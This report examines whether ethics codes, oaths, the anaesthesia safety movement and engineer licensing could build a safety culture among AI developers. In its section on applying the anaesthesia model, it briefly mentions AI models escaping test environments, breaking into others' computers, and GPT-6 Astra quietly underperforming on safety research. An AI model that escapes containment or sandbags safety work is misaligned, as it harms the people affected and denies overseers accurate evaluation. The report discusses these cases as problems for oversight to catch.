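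## A culture of responsibility: codes of ethics and oaths

A standard for containing AI models helps only if an engineer who finds an open network connection the night before a release reports it and a manager listens. Supporters of a safety society hope to make this normal by building a culture of responsibility, in which people who develop AI treat preventing harm as part of their job and expect the same of their colleagues. They usually propose a code of ethics, an oath or both.

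### Code, oath and safety culture

A code of ethics is a written statement of the duties that members of a profession accept. An oath is a personal promise, usually made aloud in front of others. A safety culture consists of the shared habits and priorities that determine whether safety gets attention when it conflicts with other goals. The term "safety culture" became common after 1986, when international experts used it to explain the Chernobyl accident. A professional society can write a code and hold an oath ceremony, but safety culture depends mostly on the employer.

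Each could lead the engineer to report the open connection, but by a different route.

| | How it could work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Code | She sees that the connection is a hazard the code covers, remembers her duty to report it and cites the code to her manager | She doesn't notice the hazard, or the wording is too vague to settle anything |
| Oath | She remembers promising to protect the public and doesn't want to break her word | The memory has faded, or she persuades herself that the promise doesn't apply |
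| Safety culture | Her colleagues report such things every week, and her manager has the authority to delay the release | Managers praise reporting but promote the people who meet deadlines |

A code of ethics leads an engineer to report a hazard only if she notices the hazard, remembers the code, finds a clear answer in it and speaks up despite the deadline. If each step has a 50 percent chance of happening, the code would lead her to report the hazard about 6 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Showing her the code that morning, so that she is certain to remember it, would raise the figure only to 12.5 percent.

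Ethical problems can be hard for engineers to notice. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of how computer science students choose jobs, describes earlier research in which software engineers thought the ethical consequences of their work were too many steps removed to concern them. Engineers who did identify a problem often lacked the power to fix it.

### An experiment with the computing code

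McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) affects ethical decisions. They wrote short scenarios, many based on dilemmas that developers had posted online, and kept 11. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's cars ran software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

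The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Each imagined starting work as a lead developer. The researchers told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. For each scenario, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

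The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers in any of the 11 scenarios. In the Volkswagen scenario, 43 percent of the professionals who had seen the code said they would write the test-evading software, compared with 38 percent of those who had not.

Both groups heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment shows only what the code adds to a general appeal. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points on any one scenario. It also measured what people said they would do, with no real deadline or boss, although Mittelstadt cites it as evidence about engineers' day-to-day decisions. The hypothetical setting arguably makes the result more discouraging, because giving a good answer should be easier than behaving well.

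More encouragingly, none of the nineteen students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the software, while the other students were significantly more willing. A story about real consequences may stay with people better than a list of principles. But the researchers did not randomly assign knowledge of the scandal, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

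Research on other codes is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies of simulated decisions in which people made fewer unethical choices when there was a code, and two that found no effect.

### Honour codes and moral reminders

In surveys from the 1990s, students at American colleges with honour codes reported less cheating than students at colleges without them. But the written code may not be the cause, because students choose their college and honour codes often come with student courts and unsupervised exams.

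Experiments avoid this problem, but two of the most famous have not held up. In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported that recalling the Ten Commandments stopped people from cheating. Their participants solved number puzzles, reported their own scores and had a chance of winning $10 for each puzzle. Those who first tried to list the commandments claimed to have solved 2.77 puzzles on average, compared with 4.22 for those who listed books they had read. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues repeated the experiment in many laboratories for their 2018 *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*. Among 4,674 participants at 19 of those laboratories, those who recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 more puzzles, a difference that could easily be chance.

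A 2012 paper reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration of truthfulness at the top of a form rather than the bottom, and governments tried the idea. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) then reported six larger studies, with 5,794 participants, that found no benefit. All five of the original researchers took part. Data Colada, a blog that investigates research data, later published evidence that someone had fabricated the data in the 2012 paper's largest study, which covered 13,488 car insurance customers. The journal withdrew the paper in *Retraction for Shu et al* (2021).

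These failures provide little evidence about oaths. Kristal and colleagues compared two positions for the signature on a form, and stressed that they were making no claim about honour codes or oaths in general.

Explicit promises have done better. In an online tax game with 21,506 British and American participants, 10 of 21 honesty oaths significantly increased compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The wording evidently matters, and experts failed to predict which versions would work best. But the players made their decisions soon after taking the oath, whereas an engineer who takes one at graduation might not face the important decision until ten years later.

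A pledge can even backfire. In one study, students who signed an honesty declaration before an exam appeared to cheat more than those who didn't, perhaps because the request suggested that cheating was common. An oath for AI developers would be seriously flawed if it similarly suggested that misconduct was common. Ana, the developer who will refuse to build a biased hiring tool only if she expects Ben to refuse too, needs the oath to make her trust him more.

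### The Dutch bankers' oath

The most useful evidence on professional oaths comes from banking. The Netherlands has required bank executives to take an oath since January 2013, according to CMS Law-Now's *Individual accountability, the new regime for banks in the Netherlands* (2015), and extended the requirement to all bank employees in 2015. The oath includes promises to balance the interests of everyone the bank affects and to "make the customer's interests central". Employees who break the accompanying code of conduct can face disciplinary action.

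The survey *Swearing to be a Good Banker* notes that the government had no empirical study to support the bankers' oath. Bank employees in the survey tended to oppose it.

For *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, Weitzel and Kirchler (2022) sent trained mystery shoppers to 201 branches of two Dutch banks. Each shopper had €12,000 in savings and asked about a loan to buy an €8,000 car. A Dutch institute for household finance advised someone in this position to keep about €3,800 in reserve, so the shopper could pay for the car from savings, and a loan would mainly benefit the bank. Some shoppers asked the adviser a question before describing the purchase.

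| What the shopper asked first | Advisers who favoured the loan over savings |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 of 67 (46%) |
| How the bank protects its customers' interests | 24 of 67 (36%) |
| What the bankers' oath is for | 20 of 67 (30%) |

Only the question about the oath had a statistically significant effect. It worked largely by making more advisers neutral. The share who favoured neither option rose from 4.5 to 17.9 percent, while the average strength of the advice to borrow hardly changed. Dutch policy experts had predicted a larger improvement.

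Every adviser had already taken the oath, so the experiment measured the effect of a reminder rather than of the oath itself. Without a reminder, almost half of them still favoured the loan. A customer who asks about the oath may also seem more likely to complain. The results for the two questions differed by only four advisers, which is too few to support Weitzel and Kirchler's view that mentioning the oath does more than draw attention to customers' interests. They base that view on the lack of a significant effect from the more general question.

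Measuring the effect of the oath itself would require comparing bankers who took it with similar bankers who had not, and the Dutch law left none who had not. Belgium has since introduced its own oath for bank employees who deal with customers and for their supervisors. Together they make up to 60 percent of staff, according to Febelfin's *Banker's oath*. A country could find out whether an oath works by introducing it first at randomly chosen branches.

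### The iron ring

*A Hippocratic Oath for mathematicians?* (2021) recounts that in 2018 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded to two Microsoft executives by proposing an oath for AI, adapted from a modern version of the Hippocratic oath. Engineers in Canada have had an oath for a century.

In 1922 Herbert Haultain, a mining engineer at the University of Toronto, called for an oath to unite Canadian engineers. Rudyard Kipling wrote a ceremony, the Ritual of the Calling of an Engineer, and the first engineers went through it in 1925. Graduating engineers still promise not to tolerate bad workmanship or faulty materials. Each receives a plain ring of iron or stainless steel to wear on the little finger of the working hand, where it rubs against the page as they write or draw. According to a popular but false story, the first rings came from the wreck of the Quebec Bridge, which collapsed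 during construction in 1907 and killed 75 workers. The ring is not a licence, and the bodies that license engineers do not run the ceremony.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the ring makes engineers more careful. Most engineering graduates in Canada attend the ceremony, so there are few similar people to compare them with. Researchers could compare their disciplinary records with those of engineers who trained abroad and never attended, but the two groups also differ in education, employers and type of work.

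The Dutch experiment suggests the ring might help, since an engineer carries the reminder everywhere instead of waiting for a customer to mention it. But people soon stop noticing what they wear every day. A researcher could test this by asking randomly chosen engineers about their ring before giving them a design with a hidden flaw to review.

### Studies of AI developers

Researchers have run few experiments on AI developers themselves. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do this work in companies. Only two used controlled experiments, while 106 used interviews. Only nine included participants from Asia, a large gap for anyone planning an international society.

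Deng and colleagues found that developers have become more aware of ethical issues but often lack the training and organisational support to act on them. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) similarly describes developers who know principles such as fairness but struggle with vague guidance and conflicting incentives at work. A code of ethics alone would mostly give developers awareness they already have.

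*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment suggesting that practical conditions matter more than reminders. About 400 machine-learning engineers, most of them at a university bootcamp, wrote programs to predict people's mathematical ability from biographical details on a job application. The researchers gave some engineers representative training data and the rest unrepresentative data. Some of those with unrepresentative data also got a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and others got both the reminder and a jargon-free paper on how to correct the problem.

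The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing random variation rather than bias. Engineers who understood the paper reduced bias, but most did not follow its advice, and their programs performed worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Better data reduced bias the most, and a third of its benefit came from engineers working harder when they had good data.

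AI agents now write much of the code that developers used to write, so some ethical rules have moved into the agents' instructions. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao and Banyongrakkul, 2026) collected 40,079 files that developers use to instruct coding agents and, in a sample, identified 30 kinds of ethical consideration written as concrete rules for the agent. The rules mainly concern developers and others who work on the software rather than the public, and it is not known whether agents obey them. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) calls for research into whether developers who rely on agents become less likely to notice ethical problems. If they do, a code of ethics will often fail because nobody sees that there is a decision to make.

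### How people use a code after reading it

Defenders of codes can reply that these experiments mostly test the wrong thing. A code may have little effect on someone who has just read it, but it may help later, when a teacher builds a course around it, a committee uses it to discipline a member, or an engineer cites it to refuse an order. Kremer's *Social, Ethical and Professional Issues* explains that professional associations have long paired codes with review boards for this reason.

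The reply is plausible, but people can also use it to excuse any disappointing result. To make it testable, a society would have to say in advance what each use should achieve.

The evidence on training is thin. ACM says its ethics committee collects case studies and has a blog that answers developers' questions. Students' recall of the Volkswagen case suggests that cases are a good way to teach. But Weitzel and Kirchler cite an earlier study in which an ethics course at a Dutch bank had no detectable effect on the advice staff gave customers.

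A society could randomly assign new members to an ethics course based on real failures or a purely technical course. Six months later, with their employers' agreement, it could plant a realistic hazard in their routine work and count how many report it. If 30 percent of the technical group and 45 percent of the ethics group would report the hazard, the society would need about 160 people in each group to detect the difference, roughly three times as many as in each professional group in the ACM experiment.

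Discipline has more support, because the meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites found that enforcement was one of the conditions for codes to work. If enforcement is what matters, misconduct should fall after a society begins to hear cases, and fall further among members than among comparable non-members. To test this, the society would have to look for misconduct, for example through confidential surveys, because the number of complaints is misleading. Complaints may rise because members have started to trust the process, and a year may pass without any because people are afraid to complain.

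A code could also help people refuse work they think is wrong. Dignum (2022) points out in *Relational Artificial Intelligence* that professionals can use a code to account for their actions. "My profession forbids this" is easier for Ana to say than "I think this is wrong", and harder for her manager to dismiss as a personal opinion. The code also gives her a reason to expect that Ben would refuse too. But it has to be specific. Few managers would cancel a release because an employee cited a duty to avoid harm. A rule against testing a dangerous model on a machine with internet access leaves less to argue about, though even that would not protect Ana from being fired.

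Testing whether a code gives members a ground for refusing work would require records that hardly anyone keeps. A society could ask its members confidentially each year whether they had objected to a piece of work, whether they had cited the code, and what their employer did next. Members may cite the code mainly when their case is already strong, so researchers should compare objections to similar hazards. The code is not working as a ground for refusal if members hardly ever cite it, or if objections that cite it change employers' decisions no more often than those that don't.

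## Anaesthesia as a test case

The evidence that codes and oaths change behaviour is thin, but the American Society of Anesthesiologists tried much more than a code. In the 1980s, the society and a foundation it helped to launch took on some version of all four functions proposed for an AI safety society. Anaesthetists (here, doctors who specialise in anaesthesia) now have a reputation as medicine's leaders in patient safety, and in 1996 the American Medical Association and corporate partners copied the foundation for medicine as a whole. Deaths from anaesthesia have become very rare, though it is harder to establish how much of that the society achieved.

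### An insurance crisis

General anaesthesia often stops patients from breathing for themselves, so the anaesthetist passes a tube into the windpipe and connects it to a ventilator. If the tube goes into the gullet instead, or comes loose from the ventilator, the patient can suffer brain damage within minutes.

Such accidents became very expensive in the 1970s. Anaesthetists made up 3 percent of American doctors and faced 3 percent of malpractice claims, but those claims accounted for 12 percent of what insurers paid out, according to Stoelting in *APSF History*. Ellison Pierce, the society's president in 1984, recalled in the ASA Newsletter (2002) that premiums in many areas were two to three times the average for all doctors, and that anaesthetists worried about staying insured. In April 1982 the television network ABC broadcast a programme called "The Deep Sleep: 6,000 Will Die or Suffer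 Brain Damage". For months afterwards, patients arriving for surgery asked whether anaesthesia was safe.

Pierce had been collecting examples of accidents since the mid-1960s, so concern for patients was part of the motive for reform. But Pandya, Majid and Desai (2021), in *The Origins, Evolution, and Spread of Anesthesia Monitoring Standards*, trace the reforms to a group of university hospitals that wanted to lower their malpractice costs. Anaesthetists paid for one another's accidents through their premiums, so even careful doctors had a reason to want careless colleagues to improve.

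### What the society and its foundation did

In the mid-1980s the society began to study closed claims, which are malpractice cases that insurers have finished handling. Anaesthetists read the files to find out what had gone wrong. *Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia* (1990) covers 1,541 claims, of which 522 involved breathing problems. Death or brain damage followed in 85 percent of these, and the median payment was $200,000. The reviewers thought that better monitoring would have prevented 72 percent of these outcomes.

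In *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps*, reviewers of the files judged that a pulse oximeter and a capnograph, used together, could have prevented 93 percent of the preventable accidents they examined. A pulse oximeter, usually clipped to a finger, measures the oxygen in the blood. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath, and it quickly reveals a breathing tube in the gullet because the stomach gives off very little.

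Claims files don't record how many anaesthetics went well, so nobody can calculate a rate of injury from them. Reviewers who know that a patient died may also overestimate how easily someone could have prevented the death. The study was still a form of monitoring, though the society counted accidents rather than measuring the effort to prevent them.

The society's standards started at Harvard, whose nine teaching hospitals had their own malpractice insurer. A committee there wrote minimum rules for monitoring patients, and the hospitals adopted them in March 1985. According to *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986), the department had expected resistance but met none. The national society adopted similar standards on 21 October 1986. *ASA Adopts Basic Monitoring Standards* (Eichhorn, 1987) reports that the society's committee had studied claims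 files from three sources and concluded that better monitoring would do the most good.

The standards required a qualified person to stay in the room throughout every anaesthetic and keep checking the patient's oxygen, breathing, circulation and temperature. Ventilators needed an alarm that sounded if they became disconnected. Oximeters and capnographs were only "encouraged", because they were expensive and not yet available everywhere. Like the first X-ray rules, the standards listed precautions and set no limit on risk.

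The society had no power to enforce any of this, but the courts did. *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020) explains that the society deliberately called its rules "standards of care" rather than guidelines. An anaesthetist who injured a patient while wilfully ignoring them could expect to lose a malpractice suit. Compliance was still incomplete fourteen years later, when *Anaesthesiology as a model for patient safety in health care* (Gaba, 2000) mentioned reliable anecdotes of anaesthetists at reputable hospitals leaving unconscious patients alone.

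The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation worked to build a safety culture and fund research. The society gave $100,000 to launch it in 1985, and companies also contributed. Its founders kept it separate from the society so that it could discuss accidents openly. Its board included nurses, insurers, lawyers, regulators and equipment manufacturers as well as anaesthetists. The two bodies shared many leaders, which *The Evolution of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Movement in America* (2021) credits with keeping their work coordinated. The foundation sent every anaesthetist and nurse anaesthetist in the country a quarterly newsletter about accidents and how to avoid them.

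The foundation funded research itself instead of lobbying a government to do so. In its first 13 years it spent about $1.5 million on grants, which led directly or indirectly to 159 publications. Publications are a measure of activity rather than outcomes, but some of the grants supported realistic patient simulators, which let trainees practise emergencies without endangering anyone. Gaba, who was the foundation's secretary and had licensed simulator technology, thinks its greatest achievement may have been creating a group of researchers who could make a career of patient safety.

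All this was an American effort, although the idea came from an international meeting in Boston, where about 50 anaesthetists from five countries argued fiercely over monitoring equipment. APSF's *Looking Back* records that the founders considered attaching the new body to an organisation such as the World Health Organization. They soon decided against this because they expected disputes between countries to prevent the body from achieving anything. Other countries' societies and governments later adopted their own monitoring standards.

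### How many patients died

*Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries*, by Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues (2012), is the largest attempt to measure deaths from anaesthesia. They combined 87 studies covering more than 21.4 million anaesthetics, excluding any with fewer than 3,000 patients. They counted a death as due to anaesthesia alone if the original researchers had found no other cause, and as partly due to anaesthesia if the anaesthetist's conduct had contributed. Most of the studies followed patients for only a day or two after surgery.

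| Deaths per million anaesthetics | Before the 1970s | 1970s–80s | 1990s–2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due to anaesthesia alone, all countries | 357 | 52 | 34 |
| Due to anaesthesia alone, more developed countries | 357 | 32 | 25 |
| Due to anaesthesia alone, less developed countries | No data | 101 | 141 |
| Partly due to anaesthesia, more developed countries | 684 | 234 | 85 |
| From any cause, more developed countries | 10,467 | 1,982 | 1,095 |

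Patients were in worse health in the later decades, so the fall in death rates for comparable patients was probably larger. But the rates are not adjusted for type of surgery, and researchers used different rules to decide which deaths anaesthesia had caused.

Later estimates for rich countries are lower still. American death certificates from 1999 to 2005 show about 8 anaesthesia-related deaths per million hospital surgical discharges, and Pandya and colleagues put the risk for healthy patients at 1 in 400,000. Progress elsewhere is less certain. In Brazil, anaesthesia-related deaths fell from 1.75 per 10,000 before 1990 to 0.67 afterwards, but *Perioperative and anesthesia-related cardiac arrest and mortality rates in Brazil* reports that a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

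### The dispute over the figures

In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine presented anaesthesia as a model of safety. It stated that mortality had fallen from 2 in 10,000 in the 1980s to about 1 in 200,000 to 300,000, a 40- to 60-fold improvement. Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia safety*, searched for the evidence and found only one study with a rate that low.

That study was the Harvard hospitals' review of 1,001,000 healthy patients, and its rate of 1 in 200,200 corresponds to five deaths. It counted only patients who died during the operation, and only if anaesthesia was the sole cause. The Institute of Medicine compared it with a 1980s figure that used a much broader definition. The Harvard review also came out in 1989, so it can't show how safe anaesthesia became in the 1990s.

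Lagasse then examined every death within two days of surgery at two American hospital networks between 1992 and 1999. Panels of anaesthetists reviewed each case for human error. The networks gave 184,472 anaesthetics in that time, and the death rate varies greatly depending on which deaths are counted.

| Which deaths count | Deaths | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths | 347 | 1 in 532 |
| An anaesthetist's error contributed | 14 | 1 in 13,000 |
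| An anaesthetist's error was a major factor | 4 | 1 in 46,000 |
| An error contributed and someone took legal action | 3 | 1 in 61,000 |
| The same, counting only patients with no serious illness | 1 | 1 in 127,000 |
| Anaesthesia was the only cause | 0 | None |

A society could therefore report a tenfold improvement just by switching from the figure in the second row to the one in the fifth. Lagasse preferred the second-row figure, 1 in 13,000, and concluded that the rate had been stable for about a decade.

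Gaba later co-wrote a reply to Lagasse with "No myth" in its title, but had already conceded part of Lagasse's point in 2000, writing that the overall reduction in harm might be smaller than the reported fall in deaths among healthy patients having routine surgery. Gaba's argument for copying anaesthetists depends less on a particular death rate than on their willingness to admit that care was unsafe and their systematic study of accidents.

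The pooled data partly answer Lagasse. Fourteen deaths in 184,472 anaesthetics come to 76 per million. Bainbridge and colleagues found a similar rate of deaths partly due to anaesthesia in the 1990s and 2000s, 85 per million, down from 234 in the 1970s and 1980s. Lagasse's hospitals may have been much safer than hospitals of a generation earlier, even if they did not improve during the 1990s. But the comparison assumes that reviewers in both periods were equally ready to blame anaesthetists, which Lagasse had good reason to doubt.

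### Did the society cause the improvement?

The timing counts against giving the society most of the credit. In more developed countries, deaths due to anaesthesia alone fell by 91 percent between the first two periods but by only 22 percent between the last two, a change that could be due to chance. Bainbridge and colleagues note that the improvement began before the safety campaigns of the 1980s. They suggest better training, drugs, equipment and intensive care as possible causes, but the studies lacked the detail to test them. Deaths partly due to anaesthesia fell by a further 64 percent after the 1980s, so the standards could have had a larger effect on those deaths.

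In a trial published in 1993, Danish researchers tested one part of the remedy directly by randomly assigning 20,802 surgical patients to be monitored with or without a pulse oximeter. Staff with oximeters diagnosed a shortage of oxygen 19 times as often and gave more oxygen in response. Twelve of their patients showed signs of poor blood supply to the heart during the operation, compared with 26 in the other group. Yet 10 percent of patients in the oximeter group had complications afterwards, compared with 9.4 percent of the others, and the same number in each group died in hospital.

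The trial was large enough to give useful evidence about ordinary complications. If the groups were about the same size, oximeters probably reduced the complication rate by no more than a few tenths of a percentage point, if at all. But the trial was far too small to show whether oximeters prevent deaths from anaesthesia. If such deaths happen once in 10,000 operations and oximeters prevent half of them, the researchers would have expected about one death without oximeters and half a death with them. They would have needed nearly a million patients to detect that difference reliably.

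*Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014) notes that few other randomised trials of the device exist. Cochrane, the network that published the review, points out that these trials took place in countries with high standards of care, so oximeters may help more elsewhere. The trials also tested a device that the 1986 standards only encouraged. Nobody has run a trial of the standards' main requirement, that a qualified person stay in the room.

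Eichhorn, who led the committee that wrote the Harvard standards, argues that a trial of the standards as a whole would be unethical because the comparison group would go without monitoring. Stoelting adds that insisting on trial evidence can delay useful safety technology. These are good reasons to adopt an inexpensive precaution whose mechanism is well understood, but they are not evidence that it worked.

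Eichhorn's evidence for the standards' effect comes from the Harvard hospitals' own accident record and from insurance premiums. Catastrophic accidents at the hospitals fell more than fivefold after the standards were introduced, but there were few to begin with, and there was no comparison group. Premiums for Harvard's anaesthetists fell by 66 percent between 1986 and 1991, which Eichhorn takes as a sign that insurers saw less risk. But premiums also reflect competition between insurers and court decisions.

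The anaesthetists' share of all malpractice payments is more convincing evidence that anaesthesia in particular had improved, because other doctors faced the same courts and insurers. Stoelting reports that by the mid-1990s this share had fallen from 12 percent to roughly in line with their numbers. APSF (2001) reports fewer claims for death and brain damage in the 1990s than in earlier decades.

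That something may have been the new devices, which hospitals were buying anyway. Early in 1987 Pierce predicted that there would be an oximeter for every American operating room by the end of 1988, and the society didn't make oximeters compulsory until 1989. Most anaesthetists had also been following much of the 1986 standards before the society voted for them. The society probably sped up good practice and pushed reluctant members into it, which would have saved some lives, but the evidence doesn't support crediting it with a tenfold fall in deaths.

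### Would the same approach work for AI?

Four conditions made the anaesthetists' task easier, and AI has them only in part.

Deaths from anaesthesia were rare in any one hospital, but there were hundreds of similar cases across the country, each with a medical record, so they could be counted. AI developers have comparable records of smaller failures, such as harmful answers and escapes from test environments, and New York's reporting law should add to them. They have no such records for the catastrophes that worry people most.

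Insurers already held the claims data and had an interest in sharing it. AI has no comparable collection of claims, so the register of containment failures that scientists proposed in October 2026 would have to supply the data. The register would not recreate the financial incentive that anaesthetists had, because their premiums rose when colleagues made mistakes, while engineers at AI companies pay nothing extra when a model breaks into someone else's computer.

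The technical fix was also unusually clear. A capnograph shows within a few breaths that a tube is in the wrong place, and the anaesthetist can then move it. Disconnecting a test environment from the internet is a similarly simple fix for some escapes. No comparable instrument detects when a model quietly does worse work on safety research, as GPT-6 Astra did.

The biggest difference is who controls the work. An anaesthetist who read the new standards could follow most of them at the next operation, without asking a manager or losing business to a competitor. An AI developer usually can't delay a release or buy more computing power for testing. A society that wanted to copy the anaesthetists would do best to start with precautions its members can take on their own authority, such as checking network connections before they start a test.

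## Licensing AI engineers

A developer who can't delay a release would be in a stronger position if the law required a licensed engineer's signature before a model could be sold, and the developer held that licence. An employer who overruled the engineer would have to find another to sign, and anyone who signed against the profession's rules could lose their licence. A voluntary society can't arrange this by itself, because only a legislature can make it illegal to do a job without a licence.

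*The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market* (Hur, Kleiner and Wang, 2018) distinguishes three ways to regulate an occupation. Under registration, people give a government agency their names and qualifications before they start work. Under certification, anyone may do the work, but a government agency or private body tests people and certifies those who pass. Under licensing, people must meet the government's standards before they may do the work for pay. A safety society could start certifying engineers at any time. If a legislature made the certificate compulsory, a licensing body would take over the power to withdraw it, though the society might still write the exam and the standards.

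### Who would need a licence, and who would enforce it

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, makes the most detailed case for licensing AI engineers. Sharma wants the US federal government to create a licensing board for engineers who build commercial AI products. The board would include engineers and members of the public, and would first decide what counts as AI engineering. Training a model would count, but the board would decide whether compiling training data or testing a model does too. Licensed engineers would have to follow detailed technical and ethical standards. Colleagues or members of the public could report them to a tribunal, which could fine them, require retraining, or suspend or revoke their licences.

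People harmed by a product could also sue the engineer for malpractice. Sharma thinks this would protect careful engineers, because courts judge professionals by the accepted practice of their field rather than by a jury's own idea of reasonable care. Employers would probably pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, which would give them a financial reason not to push engineers to break the rules.

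*Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) proposes licensing far fewer people. Legislation would require an "AI architect" to sign off certain AI systems, and other developers would need no licence. The architect would make sure that someone had checked the training data, oversee major changes after release and explain the system's decisions to the people they affect. A regulator would keep the register, and a court could strike an architect off it. The architect's duty to the public would override any duty to the employer, and dismissing an architect for carrying it out could be unlawful. An earlier version of the proposal, *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?* (NiFhaolain and Hines, 2020), tied the architect's approval to a "Trustworthy AI" stamp for products.

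NiFhaolain and colleagues support their proposal with a count of regulated professions in Ireland. Of the 229 professions, 69 must carry insurance against claims from people harmed by their mistakes, and all 69 do work that affects health, safety or legal rights. AI affects all three, so it would fit the pattern. The count doesn't show that regulating those 69 professions made anyone safer.

BCS, the British computing society, made its proposal in February 2024, during the public outcry over the Post Office scandal. The Post Office had prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers on the evidence of faulty accounting software. *To prevent ‘AI’s Post Office’, experts should be licensed* calls for everyone in a high-stakes AI role to be on a public register and meet independent standards of ethics and competence. A register of technologists alone would not have prevented the scandal, because people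 outside computing decided to prosecute. BCS also wants safe channels for whistleblowers and wants chief executives to share the responsibility. About 19 percent of the IT professionals it surveyed reported facing an ethical challenge at work in 2023.

| | Sharma | AI architect | BCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licence or registration | Engineers who build commercial AI products | The person who signs off certain systems | Technologists in high-stakes AI roles |
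| Who enforces it | A federal board, tribunals and courts | A regulator and courts | Government, industry and professional bodies would agree on standards, with no enforcer named |
| What helps someone who objects | They can tell the employer that the order is malpractice | Dismissal could be unlawful | Whistleblowing channels |

### What happened to software engineers

Texas had let only licensed people use "engineer" as a professional title since 1937, and in June 1998 its engineering board became the first in the United States to license software engineers. Applicants with at least 12 years' experience could skip the exams, which did not cover software at the time.

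The board had asked the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society to help design an exam. ACM appointed a panel to study the question, and in May 1999 its council voted to oppose licensing as premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. In June 2000, ACM withdrew from the joint committee working with Texas.

ACM's objections were partly practical. White and Simons (2002), in *ACM’s Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers*, point out that a software engineer could get a licence only by becoming a Professional Engineer, which meant studying subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. They also thought the public would take a licence as a guarantee of reliable software, which nobody knew how to give. *Not Now, Not Like This*, an account of the ACM council's reasoning, adds that programs had no equivalent of a building code. The council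 also suspected that engineering bodies wanted a new source of fees, since fewer people were entering the older branches of engineering.

Some members of ACM's panel thought licensing was inevitable and that ACM had better help shape it, or hoped that licensing people would make the field mature. Sharma makes much the same argument about AI today. The majority replied that ACM's help would lull people into thinking a licence assured their safety.

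Texas continued licensing software engineers without ACM. A 1999 bill in the Texas Legislature to halt the new licences died in committee, and by May 2002, 44 people held a licence. Two Rice University professors wrote that year that licensing had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". According to *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, none of their students had asked about it in four years, and graduates working in the Texas software industry barely knew it existed. The professors had opposed licensing from the start, but the low numbers are consistent with their account.

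The next attempt was a campaign for a national software engineering exam, which the Texas licensing board, two IEEE bodies and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) ran from 2007. Texas had stopped licensing software engineers on experience alone in 2006, so new applicants there had to pass an exam in another branch of engineering. Ten licensing boards wrote in support of the campaign, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which sets the exams for all the states, first offered the software exam in 2013.

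Only 81 candidates took the software engineering PE exam in its first five sittings. The April 2017 sitting had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for chemical engineering and 37 for agricultural and biological engineering, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). NCEES reviews any exam that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates twice in a row, and it ended this one after the April 2019 sitting.

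Tim Miller, who ran the council's exams, told NSPE that it was hard to persuade people to take an exam if the state boards weren't regulating the profession. Few software graduates took even the preliminary exam that all engineers take at the start of their careers. Nobody tried compulsory licensing, so the exam's failure is weak evidence about whether that would work. The failure does suggest that a voluntary certificate in AI safety would attract few people unless employers or customers asked for it.

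### The industrial exemption

Most software engineers didn't need a licence because American engineering law largely exempts people who work on their employer's own products. *The Texas Engineering Practice Act* allows a company's staff to research, design and produce its products, explicitly including computer software, without a licence, as long as they don't offer engineering services to the public.

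Until 2003, the exemption did not cover an employee who had the final say over the design of a product for the public. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 277* removed that condition and added software to the list. An AI architect would replace the employee who approves a product for release, and Texas exempted such employees five years after it began licensing software engineers.

According to NSPE's *professional licensing exemptions*, 53 US states and territories have some form of exemption from engineering licensing. These exemptions date from the origins of engineering licences. Wyoming passed the first licensing law in 1907, after unqualified water speculators had called themselves engineers. Professional societies then campaigned for similar laws elsewhere. Hur and colleagues report that employers mostly opposed strict rules but would accept licensing if they could still use unlicensed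 staff for most tasks.

| Branch of engineering | Licensed in 1995 | Licensed in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | 44% | 31% |
| Electrical | 9% | 9% |
| Industrial | 8% | 9% |

Civil engineers more often work for governments or for themselves, and they design structures that stand on other people's land. The two columns come from different sources, so the fall among civil engineers may not be real. But the gap between civil engineering and the other branches is large in both years.

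Engineers disagree about whether the exemption is safe. NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* calls for abolishing it, arguing that someone in the chain of decisions should have a duty to put safety above everything else. ASME's *Industrial Exemption* (2014), a statement from one part of the mechanical engineers' society, defends it for companies that have insurance and proper safeguards. It argues that such companies already have a stake in the quality of their products, and that engineers who work across the country would otherwise need a separate licence in each state.

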